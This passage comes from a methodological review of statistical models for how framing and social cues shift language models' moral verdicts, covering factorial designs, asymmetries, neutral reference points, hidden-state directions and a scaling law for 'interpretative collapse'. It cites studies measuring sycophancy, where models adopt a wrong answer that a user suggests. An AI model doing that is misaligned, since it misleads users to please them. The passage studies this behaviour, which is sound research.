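*L*(both) − *L*(sad) − *L*(friends) + *L*(neutral)

and it should average zero if the effects add. With 200 close cases and 20 runs of each version, the standard error would be about 0.06 if the interaction were the same in every case. An interaction of 0.2 would then stand out clearly.

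Crossing register, valence, vividness and a social cue takes 16 versions of each case. With five runs of each version, the total is again 16,000 runs, but this experiment estimates all six pairwise interactions about as precisely as the smaller one estimates a single interaction. Five runs are too few to calculate log-odds for each version separately, so researchers would fit one logistic regression to all the answers. They would also need to let effects vary between cases, which widens the intervals.

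*AfriSyCo* (2026) is a useful example of such a design. It tests whether language models adopt a wrong answer to questions in African languages, and it crosses two factors, verification and how assertively the prompt presents that answer. The researchers fixed the design in advance, used the same 1,415 questions in every condition and repeated the experiment with three differently worded sets of prompts. The repetition matters because an apparent interaction may come from one awkward sentence. *AfriSyCo* acknowledges that three sets still do not represent every possible wording.

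Some combinations of framings are hard to write. Clinical prose leaves out most sensory detail and open sadness, so a version that is clinical, sad and vivid may stop being clinical. Human ratings of each version on all four properties would show whether the factors varied independently.

### Opposite cues have equal and opposite effects

Huang's fit uses the same *m* in both directions, which assumes that opposite formats have equally strong effects. This assumption often fails for social cues, as the asymmetries and backfires in Blandfort and colleagues' experiments showed. The example of the partial friend shows that the assumption can fail even for an ideal reader.

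A simple correction based on the language model's preference without a cue would not solve the problem, because the strength of that preference explained only about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry across 1,498 conditions. The direction of the relationship also differed between tasks. Cues generally moved models away from their initial preference more easily than further towards it in the questions about stereotypes, whereas the opposite held in the triage task.

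The score in *SWAYed by False Premises* compares two opposite stances, so it cannot separate their effects. The remedy is to add a version with no cue and estimate a separate effect for each direction.

### Susceptibility is the same in every case

A common push moves all verdicts in one direction, apart from noise. When the Reddit posts were retold, 1,852 verdicts flipped against the narrator and 1,254 flipped in the narrator's favour. A noise floor of 3 to 6% would account for at most about 700 flips in each direction, so the retellings must have made some judgments harsher and others more lenient. Huang's weak predictions for individual dilemmas also fit this mix of effects, although errors in the ratings would weaken them too.

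The usual extension gives each case its own effect, drawn from a bell curve. The spread of the effects can matter more than their average. If stances have a standard deviation of 1 and the effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the framing flips 15% of verdicts but produces no signed shift. An identical effect of −0.5 in every case flips 19%.

With one sad rewrite per case, researchers cannot tell whether a case is unusually sensitive to sadness or the rewrite contains an unusual phrase. They need several sad rewrites of the same case, preferably by different writers. Sensitivity to sadness should then appear across the rewrites, while an odd phrase should affect only the rewrite that contains it.

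### Noise does not depend on the framing

The additive model assumes that framing affects how much verdicts vary between runs only by shifting the probability of a given verdict. Verdicts vary more when that probability is close to 50%.

A framing could instead move a language model's probabilities toward 50%. Suppose an emotional story halves the log-odds of "wrong" in every case. A stance of 2 becomes 1, and the probability of "wrong" falls from 88% to 73%. A stance of −2 becomes −1, and the probability rises from 12% to 27%. The more likely verdict stays the same in every case, and the average shift is zero if the cases are balanced, but repeated runs on the same case disagree more often. In a collection where most acts are wrong, the average probability of "wrong" would fall, which would look like leniency.

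Researchers can distinguish a common push from hedging by plotting the log-odds of the framed versions against those of the neutral ones. A common push moves the line up or down but leaves its slope at 1, while hedging makes the slope smaller than 1. Errors in the neutral estimates also flatten the slope, so the analysis must correct for them, for example with a second set of neutral runs.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that susceptibility and noise can vary separately. In the study, language models answered a moral questionnaire repeatedly while playing different characters. Noise was measured by how much the answers varied within one character, and susceptibility by how much they varied between characters. Susceptibility differed much less between models than noise did. But sampling alone makes the characters' averages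 differ slightly, so a susceptibility score needs a correction for noise.

### A neutral framing exists

The last assumption concerns the zero point, and no amount of data can test it. Suppose researchers add a constant, *c*, to every stance and subtract it from the effect of every register. Each version of a case has exactly one register, so the total is unchanged:

(stance + *c*) + (register effect − *c*) = stance + register effect

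The two descriptions in the table therefore predict exactly the same answers.

| | Stance | Effect of plain register | Effect of clinical register | "Wrong", plain | "Wrong", clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | 55% | 43% |
| Second description | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0 | 55% | 43% |

One explanation is that clinical language makes the language model too lenient, and another is that plain language makes it too harsh. The data determine only the difference of 0.5 between the registers. They cannot determine the bias in each register, so statisticians would call that bias unidentifiable.

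Social cues have a more natural zero, because a message can simply leave out what friends think. Register has none, since every text has one. A calm text also has a tone, and a plain description still has some degree of vividness. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference:

- The original text is what a user actually wrote, but it already has a register and a tone.
- A "neutral" rewrite is easy to produce, but language models asked for neutral prose tend to write formally.
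- The average over all the framings avoids favouring one, but it changes whenever researchers add or remove a framing.
- A rating from another instrument is independent of the yes/no format, but it may have an offset of its own.

Huang chose the last option by assuming that a rating of zero corresponds to an even split between the two answers. The high correlations between instruments cannot confirm this assumption, because adding the same amount to every rating does not change a correlation.

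Many useful results do not depend on the reference, including the difference between any two framings, the flip rate between them, and the interactions in a factorial experiment. The reference does matter for claims that a framing distorted the language model's "true" judgment, and for consistency training that uses the neutral answer as its target.

### Framing as movement inside the language model

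A rival approach models framing as a change in the language model's hidden state. Let **h** be the hidden state for a case, **d** the change that a framing causes, and **w** the direction in the hidden state that separates "wrong" from "not wrong". If the log-odds of a "wrong" verdict depend linearly on **h**, the framing shifts them by **w**·**d**, the component of **d** along **w**.

The displacement model differs from the additive model only if **d** varies between cases or the verdict depends on the hidden state in a more complicated way. It can also describe a framing that moves the hidden state a long way without affecting the verdict, because the movement is at right angles to **w**.

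*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) examined three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers combined two styles of moral reasoning with approving and disapproving judgments, and found one internal direction for the style and another for the judgment. The two directions were at right angles and almost uncorrelated. Shifting a model along the style direction still changed its behaviour on conflict cases, and a general tendency to accept more acts could not explain the change. The effect of style on the verdict therefore seems to depend on the case, so a single shift applied equally to every case cannot represent it.

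The order in which the researchers applied the two directions mattered less than it did for random pairs of directions. They interpret this as evidence of independent pathways, but order-independence is a weaker condition than additivity. Two framings that each doubled the log-odds would give the same result in either order, but together they would multiply the log-odds by four, whereas additive effects would multiply them by three.

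Other studies suggest that models' internal representations are only roughly additive. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found separate but overlapping directions for different moral concerns, such as care and fairness, in models without chatbot tuning. Dilemmas that shared a concern were closer together inside the model, but their positions were only partly predictable from their components. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used the hidden states of reasoning models to predict the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer the user had suggested. A small neural network explained 1.7 to 4.1 times as much of the variation as a linear formula. This is evidence against a simple **w**·**d**, although some of the complexity may come from reasoning the models had yet to write.

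Dasdan and colleagues also hypothesize that a frame may change which computation the language model performs. For example, a dilemma set in a hospital may activate features for medical tasks, and these could be a proper part of the reasoning rather than a distraction.

Researchers could compare the two approaches by measuring **d** and **w** on half of the cases and using them to predict the shift in each remaining case. If these internal measurements predict the shifts no better than the average effect does, the additive model is better because it is simpler and also works for language models whose hidden states are not public.

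### Kim's scaling relation

Ryan SangBaek Kim proposed a rival based on an analogy with physics. It concerns "interpretative collapse", which happens when an answer to a moral conflict stops engaging with the competing values and falls back on generic reassurance, safety language or contradictory commitments. In the preprint, *A Scaling Law for Normative-Conflict-Induced Failure in Large Language Models* (2025), the collapse rate λ follows the relation

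ln λ ≈ constant − *E*/σ²

where σ² is an effective temperature of the sampling process. Physicists use equations of this form for particles that need random energy to cross a barrier of height *E*. On this reading, a language model stays coherent until randomness carries it over the barrier, and moral conflict makes the crossing more likely.

*The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Kim's account of the version published in 2026, describes more than 9,000 answers to 60 scenarios with five levels of conflict. The experiment used three families of language models, five temperatures and four levels of a disruptive persona in the prompt. Kim's essay *The Affective Thermodynamic Relationship* identifies the families as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and a third proprietary model. The fitted curves explained 93 to 94% of the variation, and the slopes were equivalent across families within a margin Kim set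 beforehand.

The main weakness is the measurement of collapse. Three trained raters each judged 1,500 answers, and any two of them agreed about 57% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.04 to 0.05, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Kim acknowledges the problem and writes that a "clean model fit does not make a contested construct clean". But if raters barely agree more often than chance on which answers collapsed, it is unclear what the curve describes. Kim also estimated collapse partly through a calibration of entropy and variance, which may account for some of the curve's smoothness.

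The shape of the curve is also weak evidence for a barrier, because ordinary sampling produces nearly the same shape. In the additive model, an unlikely answer with log-odds *L* = −3 has a probability of 4.7% at temperature 1 and 0.25% at temperature 0.5, and the logarithms of these probabilities are −3.05 and −6.00. For any unlikely answer, the logarithm of the probability is close to *L*/*T*, so plotting it against 1/*T* gives nearly a straight line. The size of *L* would then look like a barrier, even though the language model is only choosing between two options. This does not fully explain Kim's result, because collapse is a property of a whole answer rather than a single choice.

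In the statistical supplement, Kim uses a model similar to the additive one, in which the log-odds of collapse equal a baseline, plus an effect for each level of conflict, plus a random term for differences between groups of answers. Kim acknowledges that the slopes might reflect differences between prompts, which an analysis with a separate term for each scenario could reveal.

The scaling relation predicts whether an answer keeps both sides of a conflict in view, while the additive model predicts which side the verdict favours. A model's answers could discuss both sides carefully but reach a different verdict after a sad retelling, or they could give the same empty reassurance to every version. A study that recorded both outcomes for the same answers could test whether framings that increase collapse also shift verdicts.
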